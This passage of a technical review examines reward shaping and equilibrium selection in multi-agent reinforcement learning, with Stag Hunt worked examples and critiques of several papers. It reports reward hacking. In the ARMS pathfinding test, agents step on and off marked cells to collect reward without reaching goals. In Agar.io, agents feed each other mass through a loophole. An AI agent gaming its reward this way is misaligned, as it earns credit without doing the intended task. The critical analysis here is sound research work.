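*ARMS*, a method by Elie Abboud and Oren Gal, applies this idea to several agents by alternating between two phases. In the first, the agents train on a learned reward, which replaces the task reward completely, while the program stores short segments of their experience. In the second, the program draws pairs of segments, checks for each agent which segment earned more task reward, and adjusts the learned reward to agree. If the learned reward gives segments A and B totals of R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that A was better is

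exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

With totals of 1 for A and 0 for B, the predicted probability that A earned more is 73%. The training error is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if A did earn more, and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if B did. The learned reward depends on an agent's current observation and action, so the agents get feedback at every step. The agents share one reward network, so it learns from all of their experience.

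The comparisons are useful only if some segments earn more than others. If the robots have never opened the door, every segment earns zero and the ranking contains no information. Like TAR², ARMS can spread a late reward over earlier steps, but it can't help a team find its first reward.

### Why the order of returns is not enough

ARMS proves that, when the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent has the same best responses under any two reward functions that rank all possible courses of events in the same order. If this holds for every agent, the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

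The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that the other agents' observations fully determine their actions. An agent can then pick the course of events it wants, so it only needs to know which one ranks highest. When chance is involved, each choice can lead to several outcomes, so the agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

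| | Bad outcome | Middle outcome | Good outcome | Even gamble between bad and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Learned return | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Both rows rank the three outcomes in the same order, but a robot's best response can differ between them. Suppose the robot can secure the middle outcome alone or go to a heavy door where its partner turns up half the time. Going to the door has an expected return of 1.5 in both rows. That is more than the 1 the robot gets alone under the task return, but less than the 2 it gets alone under the learned return.

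The same thing can happen in the Stag Hunt, where the payoffs of 0, 3 and 4 make pushing the better choice only if the partner pushes more than 75% of the time. A learned reward of 0, 1 and 4 keeps the payoffs in the same order but lowers that threshold to 25%. Both robots pushing and both fetching are still equilibria, but each robot pushing at random 75% of the time no longer is.

During training, agents sample their actions from a probability distribution, so they do not learn in the deterministic case. The network also only approximates the ranking, from segments of 16 steps. Abboud and Gal present the theorem as the principle behind their design and acknowledge that it requires the two rankings to agree exactly.

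### Collecting reward without reaching the goal

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20 by 20 grid with obstacles on 30% of the map. Each agent had to reach a goal without colliding with the others, and then received a new goal. A path planner marked a route for each agent, and the environment gave a reward of 0.01 for every marked cell the agent entered. To make this reward sparse, Abboud and Gal gave the accumulated amount only every 20 steps.

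They used two standard learning algorithms. In IPPO, each agent estimates its future reward from its own observations. In MAPPO, a central network makes this estimate during training, using information from all the agents. The table shows the results for IPPO, with ten runs per setting for the route reward. The potential was based on grid distance to the goal. The last two columns show goals reached per 256-step episode by the whole group, converted from the reported rate.

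| Agents | Route reward: no shaping | Route reward: potential | Route reward: ARMS | Goals with ARMS, little exploration | Goals with ARMS, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 2.6 | 30.2 |

The agents collected far more route reward with ARMS than with either alternative. When the environment gave the reward immediately, ARMS had no advantage, as one would expect.

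But the agents that collected all this reward hardly ever reached a goal. They had learned to step off a marked cell and back onto it, which gave them a reward of 0.01 every second step. The flaw was already in the environment's reward, which adds reward when an agent enters a marked cell but subtracts nothing when it leaves. A ranking based on that reward favours the same behaviour, so the reward ARMS learns can have the same flaw.

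Abboud and Gal also describe a feedback loop. Early in training, agents block one another and see only a narrow range of situations. The reward network learns from those situations, and adapting to its rewards keeps the agents in the same range. Raising the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35 weakened this loop, and the agents reached more goals. The results varied widely, though, and with 8 and 16 agents the standard deviation exceeded the average.

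With more exploration, ARMS also reduced collisions on 50 maps that the agents had not trained on. Groups of 32 agents had 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with the potential and 7.8 without shaping. The agents might have coordinated better, but agents that step back and forth in one place also have fewer chances to collide. Abboud and Gal conclude that their agents complete tasks more often than the baseline, but they report the number of goals reached only for ARMS, so we can't tell whether it solved the pathfinding task better than the alternatives.

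### A separate reward network for each agent

Training a shared reward network requires collecting all agents' experience in one place. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, instead gave each agent its own network, which used only what that agent could observe. Each agent added its network's output to its ordinary reward and trained the network together with its policy. The method has no step that ties the learned reward to the task, as the ranking in ARMS does.

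In the test, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and Akella trained each method for 5,000 episodes with three random seeds.

| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Separate reward networks | −24.20 | 0.888 |

The separate networks did no better than IPPO, and the difference of about one point was not statistically significant (p = 0.421). Akella concludes that learned shaping cannot overcome the limits of decentralized learning and that close coordination requires centralized training.

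The comparison with MAPPO is hard to interpret. The stated task reward is the negative sum of each agent's distance to its nearest landmark, minus a penalty for collisions, so it cannot be above zero. MAPPO's average reward of 1.92 must include something else, probably the hand-made bonuses for approaching and covering landmarks. MAPPO also covered the fewest landmarks. Akella attributes this to clever positioning, but under the stated formula an agent avoids a distance penalty only by standing on a landmark.

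The paper is also inconsistent about its training settings. One passage says the separate-network agents get the same hand-made bonuses as the others, but another passage and the table of settings leave them out. The table also lists a higher learning rate for MAPPO, although the main text gives one rate for all methods. The 26-point gap may therefore be between methods trained under different settings.

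Akella also sketches a proof that rewards based on one agent's observations need not lead the group to its best joint policy. The same is true of many games without any shaping, such as the one with two doors, where both robots can settle on the worse door. The proof doesn't rule out that a local reward could help. The learned reward in ARMS also uses only local observations, although the agents share the network that produces it.

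At most, the experiment shows that one network design didn't help three independent learners in one task. Akella acknowledges the single environment, small team and choice of network as limitations, and they make the experiment too narrow to support a claim about a fundamental limit.

### Reward programs for Overcooked

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that designers should describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and let a language model write the reward code. Urgun and Gungor tried a version of this in Overcooked, with two cooks and a reward of 20 for each delivered soup.

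The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the quantities the simulator reports. It writes a program that reads these quantities at every step and outputs an extra reward for each cook. For instance, the program might reward a cook for putting an ingredient in a pot.

Every program must pass checks before training. It has to accept the right inputs, return one number per cook, give the same output for the same input, keep its rewards within fixed limits and handle missing data. If a program crashes, the language model gets the error message and a limited number of attempts to fix the code. These checks catch faulty code but not bad incentives. A program that rewards a cook for picking up and putting down the same onion could pass all of them.

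The next stage has to reveal any bad incentives. For each program, Urgun and Gungor train a new pair of cooks from scratch with MAPPO, using the task reward plus the program's reward, and then measure only the task return. If they reused the cooks, a program would get credit for skills learned under an earlier one. The search covers two generations of four programs, with 21 rounds of training for each program. The language model sees the results of the first generation before it writes the second.

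| Layout | Return: task reward only | Return: generation 1 | Return: generation 2 | Deliveries: task reward only | Deliveries: generation 1 | Deliveries: generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

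The largest relative gains came in Coordination Ring, where the cooks move around a narrow circuit and easily block each other, and in Forced Coordination, where they have to pass items across a counter. In Coordination Ring, invalid deliveries also fell from 11.30 to 0.85 per episode.

The table's figure of 0.15 deliveries in Coordination Ring looks wrong. Deliveries rise from 0.15 to 7.65, a 51-fold increase, but Urgun and Gungor call it nearly 12-fold. The return does rise nearly 12-fold, from 13 to 153. At 20 points per soup, a return of 13 corresponds to 0.65 deliveries, so 0.15 may be a misprint for 0.65. With either figure, cooks with only the task reward delivered less than one soup on average in this layout.

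The baseline has no hand-written shaping rewards, so the experiment shows that the generated rewards were better than no extra reward, but not that they were as good as rewards a person would write. Urgun and Gungor report that the method reduces the need for manual design, but supporting that claim would require a comparison with hand-written rewards.

The reported spread, such as 153 ± 24, is also over evaluation episodes rather than separate training runs. It measures how much one trained pair varies from game to game, and gives little indication of how much the result would change if someone repeated the search. Variation between runs matters because the search picks the best of eight trained pairs, while the baseline appears to be a single pair. Even if all the programs were useless, the best of eight runs would on average score about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, assuming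 normally distributed results. In Cramped Room, a standard deviation of 28 points between runs would explain the whole gain of 40. In Coordination Ring, the standard deviation would have to be about 100 points, which is implausible when the baseline scores 13.

A reward chosen for one kitchen might also fail in another. *GARDEN* (2026) addresses this with a language model that examines the environment's code, the training records and the agents' behaviour, and tests draft rewards in trial runs. The learning algorithm and the rule for choosing the final reward stay fixed. In scenarios not used to design it, the final reward raised returns by 58.2% and 52.5% over the default rewards in two Overcooked layouts. In two combat scenarios from the SMAX benchmark, it raised the average win rate from 51.0% to 89.9%. Testing on new scenarios makes it less likely that a lucky training run explains the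 gain.

### Three measures of how the cooks work together

Urgun and Gungor also calculate three diagnostics for each program and include them in the feedback to the language model, but do not use them to select the winner.

Payoff imbalance measures how unevenly a program distributes its extra reward. For two cooks with total extra rewards S₁ and S₂, it is

|S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

If one cook gets 9 and the other 1, the imbalance is 8/10 = 0.8, and if both get 5, it is zero. In Forced Coordination, imbalance fell substantially between generations, which suggests that the later programs gave both cooks in the handoff something to learn from.

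Incentive alignment is the correlation between the cooks' extra rewards from step to step. It is 1 if the rewards always rise and fall together. A low value can indicate conflicting incentives, but it can also result from taking turns. Suppose over four steps a program rewards the first cook with 1 for putting an onion on the counter, then the second cook with 1 for picking it up. The correlation is −0.33, even though the handoff went perfectly. Alignment rose between generations in every layout except Forced Coordination, the one that depends most on such handoffs.

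Action coupling measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's. It divides the mutual information between their actions by the geometric mean of the two actions' entropies. The result is 0 if the actions are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Coupling rose in all four layouts, but it can also be high when two cooks keep blocking each other in a corridor.

The reported averages include only programs above a minimum task return, so part of each trend may come from which programs qualified. Urgun and Gungor describe the diagnostics as summaries of behaviour, not as evidence that the cooks have reached an equilibrium.

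### Using pictures to set potentials

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to define in code, such as a football team keeping its shape. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and sentences into vectors, with similar vectors for similar meanings. At each step, the program draws the pitch from above and compares the drawing with a sentence about, for example, a coordinated attack by the blue team. The similarity is the potential. If it rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and γ = 0.995, the shaping reward is 0.995 × 0.25 − 0.20 ≈ 0.049, which the method multiplies by 0.5 before adding it to the task reward.

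A good team has to do more than attack, so every 50 rounds of training a second model uses a replay to choose the next sentence from a list, which includes sentences about passing, defending and keeping formation. With a single fixed sentence, the teams developed one-sided styles. For example, a sentence about attacking led to more shots, and one about dribbling led to more passes.

Ma and colleagues tested the method in full eleven-a-side matches where only goals earned a reward. It finished with a higher win rate than MAPPO, IPPO and a related algorithm, HAPPO, against both an easy and a hard opponent. It also beat a version of MAPPO that used a potential based on how dangerous each position on the pitch was at the 2018 World Cup. Against the easy opponent, it learned more slowly than most of these methods. Ma and colleagues give the win rates only as curves, so the exact size of the advantage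 is unclear.

Against the hard opponent, teams trained without visual guidance showed a familiar laziness, with one player dribbling towards the goal while the others ran to the sideline or gathered in a corner. The team trained with the picture-based potential spread out and passed, and in one example scored after three passes. A single attack can't show how often the players cooperated, but the team also did better than MAPPO on all six measures of playing style that Ma and colleagues compared.

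The size of the shaping reward affected the win rate, even though potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria at any size. Doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 lowered the win rate because the frequent shaping rewards outweighed the rare reward for a goal. Reducing the weight to 0.1 also lowered the win rate.

### Asking which robot contributed more

The football potential is the same for every player, so it doesn't distinguish a lazy agent from a useful one. *MARS-RA* gives each agent its own potential. At each decision during training, a vision-language model compares pictures from two robots' cameras and judges which robot is contributing more to the team. It judges each pair in both orders because such models can favour whichever picture comes first.

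The program then gives each robot a score c that best explains the judgements. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores, the probability that robot 1 wins a comparison with robot 2 is

exp(c₁) / (exp(c₁) + exp(c₂))

If robot 1 wins three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The program converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, here 0.75 and 0.25, and uses them as potentials.

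Because the shares always add up to 1, one robot's potential can rise only if a teammate's falls. If both robots improve equally, neither gets a positive shaping reward. This rivalry doesn't change the robots' best responses, because the shaping is potential-based, but it could still affect what they try first.

Dawei Wang and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks in which robots could run out of battery, drop out and return later. The robots received a reward of 1 for finishing the task and −1 for a collision or for running out of time. Each test used five random seeds and 50 million steps.

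| Task | Robots | Success with MAPPO alone | Success with MARS-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through a gate | 2 | 2% | 52% |
| Herd sheep into another room | 3 | 6% | 68% |
| Collect balls | 4 | 3% | 46% |

The success rates in the paper's text are slightly higher than those in its table, with more than 70% for herding sheep. The other methods compared, including the picture-based potential from Ma and colleagues, all stayed below 50%. Asking the vision-language model to score each robot, instead of making pairwise comparisons, led to unstable and generally worse results on these tasks. In Overcooked, where progress is easier to see, direct scores worked about as well as comparisons.

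Measured against a detailed reward that the simulator can calculate, GPT-5.1's judgements were right 72% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 70% and the smallest model's 43%. Random guessing between a win, a loss and a tie would be right about a third of the time. Most mistakes occurred when all the robots faced a wall and their pictures showed almost nothing useful.

Repeated comparisons reduce random errors. The paper gives a bound on the error that halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. But the scores converge to the model's stable preference, which may not match the robots' true contributions. If the model always favours the robot closest to the gate, more comparisons only make the scores reflect that bias more precisely.

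The vision-language model is needed only during training. In a test with two real robots, policies trained in a simulated copy of the room got both robots through the gate in 16 of 25 attempts.

### What task return can and cannot reveal

Urgun and Gungor select rewards by task return, which guards against agents that collect bonuses without doing the task. If a program leads two cooks to pass an onion back and forth, they deliver no soup and score zero, however much extra reward they collect. GOV-REK had weaker protection because its search also counted the extra reward.

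This protection depends on measuring success at the actual task. In the pathfinding experiment, selecting agents by route reward would have favoured those that stepped back and forth, even though they would have been rejected on the number of goals reached. The protection also requires at least one program to lead to some success. If all eight pairs of cooks deliver nothing, the search has no basis for choosing between their rewards.

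Task return also doesn't show who did the work. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate kitchen and can complete an order alone. If one program leads to 19 deliveries, all by the same cook, and a second program leads to 18 deliveries shared between both cooks, the search keeps the first program even though one cook stands idle. Two of the diagnostics could also miss the problem. A program that rewards both cooks equally whenever either one fills a pot has a payoff imbalance of 0 and an incentive alignment of 1, even if the same cook fills every pot. Action coupling might expose the idle cook, because a cook who never moves isn't responding to a partner, but the search doesn't use that measure to choose a program.

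## Can extra reward lead learners to the better of two equilibria?

Choosing agents by task return can't help if training in a Stag Hunt always ends at the worse equilibrium, and potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee that agents reach the better one. The methods in this section change the agents' incentives, at least during training, to make the better equilibrium easier to reach.

### Why independent learners settle on the safe choice

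Suppose two agents each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. An agent gets h = 2 if both hunt and g = −4 if it hunts alone. If it forages, it gets c = 1 when its partner hunts and m = 1 when its partner forages too. The values of h, c and m come from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), which varied g to make hunting more or less risky.

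If an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p, its average reward is ph + (1 − p)g for hunting and pc + (1 − p)m for foraging. Hunting is therefore better when

p(h − c) > (1 − p)(m − g)

The left side is what the agent gains by hunting when its partner hunts, and the right side is what it loses by hunting when its partner doesn't. Solving for p gives the threshold

p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g))

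Here p* = 5 / (1 + 5) ≈ 0.83. Untrained agents hunt about half the time, which is below p*, so each earns more by foraging. Both learn to hunt less, which makes hunting even less rewarding for the other, as with the two robots at the heavy door.

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. In a symmetric game like this one, game theorists call the equilibrium with the larger basin risk-dominant. Foraging is risk-dominant when p* is above one half, that is, when a lone hunter loses more than a pair of hunters gains. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) gives the same explanation for why learners that occasionally act at random may settle on the safe equilibrium.

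In a simulation of 200,000 learners in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents that took account of how their partners were learning all learned to hunt the stag. Those using ordinary policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they earn more reward, mostly ended up at the safe equilibrium. The outcome depends on the payoffs, though. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), where the threshold was exactly one half, the baseline learners all learned to hunt the stag.

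### Caring about the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer change the agent's objective to

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 weighs its own reward and its partner's equally. Agents that give weight to their partner's reward are called prosocial.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward | Average (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
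| Hunts | Hunts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunts | Forages | −4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Forages | Hunts | 1 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Forages | Forages | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Putting the averages into the same formula gives

p* = (1 + 1.5) / ((2 + 1.5) + (1 + 1.5)) = 2.5 / 6 ≈ 0.42

The threshold halves for two reasons. Hunting alone looks less bad because the partner still gets its 1, and foraging looks worse when it leaves a partner to hunt alone. An agent whose partner starts out hunting half the time now does better by hunting.

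Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem covers every game with h > c ≥ m > g. The basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. There is also a value of α, at most 1, at which a single agent makes joint hunting the only place where learning can end, apart from extreme starting points. The proof repeats the calculation above for any α, which gives

p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / ((h − c) + (m − g))

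This falls to zero at α = (m − g) / (c − g). In the example that is 5/5 = 1, so only an agent that ignores its own reward would always hunt. If foraging while the partner hunts gives more reward than foraging together, a smaller α is enough, for example 1/4 when h = 5, c = 4, m = 1 and g = 0.

Joint hunting remains an equilibrium throughout because it gives both agents their highest reward. A corollary extends the result to symmetric games with more actions, provided every pair of actions forms a Stag Hunt.

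### Why one prosocial agent can be enough

With two players, a prosocial agent only has to hunt often enough to pass its partner's threshold, above which even an entirely selfish partner earns more by hunting.

To see how much this helps, suppose each agent starts with a probability of hunting drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both agents learn to hunt more if both probabilities exceed their thresholds, and less if both fall short. Otherwise, the result depends on the learning rule. The last column assumes that each agent changes its probability at a rate proportional to what it gains from hunting. Under this rule, the pair learns to hunt if the two starting probabilities add up to more than the sum of the two thresholds.

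| | Thresholds | Certain to end in hunting | Certain to end in foraging | Ends in hunting under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0.83, 0.83 | 3% | 69% | 6% |
| One prosocial | 0.42, 0.83 | 10% | 35% | 28% |
| Both prosocial | 0.42, 0.42 | 34% | 17% | 65% |

Becoming prosocial can benefit the agent itself. Its own task reward is 2 if the pair learns to hunt and 1 if they learn to forage. Becoming prosocial raises its expected final task reward from 1.06 to 1.28, and its partner gains the same amount. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's task reward could therefore choose to make it prosocial.

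In the table, a second prosocial agent still helps a good deal. But when Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs with policy gradient for a range of values of g, pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two. Neither guaranteed joint hunting.

The partner also has to be able to learn. Suppose it follows a fixed policy of hunting 60% of the time. That is above the prosocial agent's threshold, so the agent hunts and gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 per round, when it could have had 1 by foraging. And if the game is really a social dilemma, the partner may exploit the prosocial agent.

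### Why one is often not enough in a larger group

Peysakhovich and Lerer next tested groups of five agents on networks. In each round, each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four outer agents were connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group learned to hunt. When every agent was connected to every other, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

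The thresholds explain the difference. An outer agent in the star plays only against the centre, so if the centre always hunts, hunting is the outer agent's best response. In the fully connected group, one reliable hunter is only a quarter of each other agent's neighbours. Hunting is a selfish agent's best response only if its neighbours hunt at least 83% of the time on average, so the other three must average at least 78%.

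The weak-link game was harder still. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives the group's lowest effort times a multiplier A, minus its own effort. When A is above 1, any outcome where all five choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and the best one is for everyone to choose 5. Groups coordinated poorly even when all players were prosocial and A was high.

Suppose the other four players choose at random. Raising one's effort from 4 to 5 subtracts 1 from one's reward and helps only if all four chose 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds, so the extra effort raises expected reward only if A exceeds 1,296. A prosocial player in this test averaged its own reward with the group's mean reward. With equal weights, the extra effort subtracts 0.6 instead of 1, but A would still have to exceed about 778.

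Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, using agents that pursue a stag whatever the reward. In their model of a very large population, all the other agents come to hunt stag too once the share of committed hunters passes a tipping point. They also simulated a 20 by 20 grid with stags and hares, where the other agents inferred their neighbours' targets and planned accordingly.

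- If a stag needed only two hunters, committed agents lowered the group's payoff, because they were inflexible at a task the planners could already do.
- If it needed three or four, a few committed agents helped but too many did harm.
- If it needed five or six, each additional committed agent helped.
- If it needed seven or more, a few made no difference, and the group improved only above a critical mass.

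### Grid games and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested games that last many steps, using neural networks that learned from images of the board or screen. In their grid version of the Stag Hunt, an agent earns 1 for picking a plant, each agent earns 5 if they catch the stag together, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses g. The stag moves towards the nearest agent. In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 to both agents, so an agent gains from waiting only if the other waits too.

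In Escalation, both agents receive a reward of 1 each time they step together onto a lit square. If one leaves the path, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of their streak. The Atari test adapts Pong in the same way. Both players receive 1 for every hit, and when one misses the ball, the other receives a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far.

Prosocial agents generally coordinated better in all four games, and higher risk made coordination worse. Making only one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but did little in the grid Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this difference to early, random play. In Harvest, agents often come across mature plants by chance, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Stag Hunt, the agent being chased usually meets the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. Making both agents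 prosocial works better because each then has a reason to keep its partner from being hurt.

In another version the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt it because they rarely reached it at the same moment by chance. Rewarding each agent for its partner's reward doesn't help while neither has received any.

More recent tests of reward sharing give mixed results. Guo and colleagues let agents exchange part of their rewards in Coop Mining, where one agent can mine iron but gold requires a group. Returns rose from 446 to 727 when a teammate's reward counted a quarter as much as an agent's own, and further sharing added almost nothing. In Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away, the same amount of sharing raised returns only from 105 to 184, and a fully shared reward raised them to 505. These tests don't show what one prosocial agent could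 do, because all the agents shared their rewards. Coop Mining is also partly a social dilemma, because an agent can earn more by collecting the iron that cooperators leave behind.

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) gives agents that schedule household appliances a bonus reward based on total electricity demand and the resulting prices. With this bonus, the agents reached the socially better equilibrium more often. The bonus uses only information that every agent can observe, so an agent doesn't need to know its neighbours' rewards.

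### Training under random rewards

A designer who controls all the agents during training can also change the game itself. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) write the reward as a weighted sum of a few events, such as catching prey together or meeting it alone. They draw many random sets of weights and train a separate pair of agents under each. They then run every pair in the original game, keep the pair that earns the most reward, and continue training it on the original reward.

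Their argument begins with a limit on ordinary training. In the example above, policy gradient can't lead to joint hunting from any start where both agents immediately learn to hunt less. These are 69% of all starts, so ordinary training succeeds at most 31% of the time. The limit falls as the risk grows, to about 4% with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −50.

Now suppose all four payoffs are random numbers between −1 and 1. In half of these games h exceeds c, and in half g exceeds m. In a quarter of them both are true, so hunting is best whatever the partner does, and training always ends in hunting. Some other games lead to hunting from favourable starts. Tang and colleagues calculate that a run ends somewhere other than joint hunting at most 60% of the time, so at least one of N runs finds it with probability at least

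1 − 0.6ᴺ

With five runs, that is 92%, no matter how dangerous hunting is in the original game. Five ordinary runs in the game with g = −50 would succeed at most 18% of the time.

The agents that learned to hunt under a random reward can keep hunting in the original game because joint hunting is an equilibrium there too. The random rewards are needed only to reach that equilibrium. In general, a policy learned under a changed reward may not be an equilibrium of the original game, which is one reason for the final stage of training.

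Tang and colleagues tested the method on ten rounds of the game with g = −50. Agents trained on the original payoffs always foraged and earned 20 between them. With a reward of 4 for hunting together and 0 for everything else, they earned 74.8 in the original game, close to the maximum of 80. But with a reward of 4 whenever exactly one agent hunted, they earned −470. Random rewards can lead to losses like this, so the method depends on testing every pair in the original game.

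### Results in larger games

Monster-Hunt resembles Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid game. Each agent earns 5 when they catch the monster together, loses 2 for meeting it alone, and earns 2 for an apple. Reward randomization found a better strategy than all six methods it was compared with, including ordinary policy gradient with a shared reward. In some runs under random rewards, the agents met in a corner and waited for the monster. After further training on the original reward, they always learned to meet first and then go after it together. The method also worked with three agents.

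In Escalation, removing the penalty for a broken streak was enough for agents to learn the best strategy. They kept to the path even when Tang and colleagues restored the penalty.

The largest test used Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents hunted fast cells controlled by a script. They could surround these cells by staying close together, but the larger agent could then eat the smaller. In the standard version, but not the aggressive one, an agent lost reward when another cell ate part of its mass. The table gives averages per episode over three training runs. In a joint hunt, one agent caught a scripted cell while the other was nearby.

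| Training | Standard: reward | Standard: joint hunts | Aggressive: reward | Aggressive: joint hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.08 | 0.48 | 3.55 | 0.03 |
| Original reward, best of several parallel runs | 3.82 | 1.94 | 3.35 | 0.01 |
| Shared reward | 3.84 | 2.20 | 4.62 | 0.03 |
| Reward randomization with further training | 4.34 | 2.03 | 8.91 | 2.04 |

In the standard version, the best altered reward was a shared reward, which did no better than picking the best of several ordinary runs. The method's lead comes from the further training.

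The lead is much larger in the aggressive version, partly because of a loophole. Agents there earn reward for eating a partner and lose none for being eaten, so they learned to take turns splitting off mass for each other to eat. This loop resembles passing a package back and forth for a handoff bonus, but here it earns the original reward, so further training strengthens it. The last column shows that the agents did learn to hunt together, but part of the 8.91 comes from feeding each other.

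In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) also train agents in a modified game to obtain varied policies. They require every policy to be a best response to some possible partner, which rules out strategies that make sense only as sabotage.

### Changing the attitude to risk

Hunting is unattractive because of the risk, so another option is to leave the rewards alone and change how agents evaluate risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average reward R with

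(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR))

A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative β to bad ones. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average. In the example with g = −4, the threshold for hunting falls from 0.83 to 0.37 at β = 1 and rises to 0.996 at β = −1. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, when agents rarely make mistakes, a large, sufficiently risk-seeking population spends nearly all its time at the better equilibrium. They don't show how long the population takes to reach it.

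Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn the same idea into a learning algorithm and report better coordination than with risk-neutral agents. Their method applies only to teams with one shared reward.

The caution that these methods remove can be useful. In a multi-step Stag Hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), less cautious agents earned team returns near 60 by hunting, while more cautious ones earned about 20. When a partner's behaviour became noisy, the hunters' returns dropped sharply, but the cautious agents kept most of theirs.

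Tang and colleagues tried to get both benefits by training an agent against the varied partners that random rewards had produced. In the ten-round game, the agent hunted in 9.3 rounds on average with a partner that always hunted and in 3.6 with one that never did, though the second figure varied widely between runs. Each lone hunt earned −50, so the agent still lost a lot of reward while finding out what kind of partner it had.

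### When agents rank the equilibria differently

Reward randomization requires a measure for ranking the trained pairs. In Tang and colleagues' games, every equilibrium they found gave both players equal rewards, so either player's reward could serve as the measure. Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem similarly relies on both agents preferring the same equilibrium.

Suppose instead that two robots must push the same door. If both push the left door, robot 1 gets a reward of 5 and robot 2 gets 2. If both push the right door, each gets 3, and if they push different doors, neither gets anything. Both pushing left and both pushing right are equilibria, but robot 1 does better with the left door and robot 2 with the right. A selfish robot 2 goes left only if it expects robot 1 to do so more than 60% of the time. If robot 2 weighs both robots' rewards equally, the left door is worth 3.5 to it and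 the right door 3, so its threshold falls to 46%. Making robot 2 prosocial therefore steers it towards the door that gives it less reward.

The designer faces the same disagreement when choosing among trained pairs. Ranking them by total reward favours the left door, 7 to 6, but ranking them by the lower of the two rewards favours the right door, 3 to 2.

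## Do social preferences produce cooperation when cooperating is costly?

Two robots that rank the doors differently still both gain by pushing the same one, but in a one-shot social dilemma, the outcome that is better for everyone isn't an equilibrium. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. As at the gap in the corridor, defecting earns an agent more whatever its partner does, so neither assurance about the partner nor potential-based shaping helps. Better exploration doesn't help either, because an agent that discovers mutual cooperation can also discover that defecting would get it 2 more. A social preference can make cooperation stable because it changes the payoffs the agents learn from.

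The table shows this game under two social preferences. The prosocial agent weighs its own reward and its partner's equally, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's Stag Hunt experiments. The inequity-averse agent subtracts half of any gap between the two rewards from its own, whether it is ahead or behind.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's task reward | Value to a prosocial agent | Value to an inequity-averse agent |
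|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

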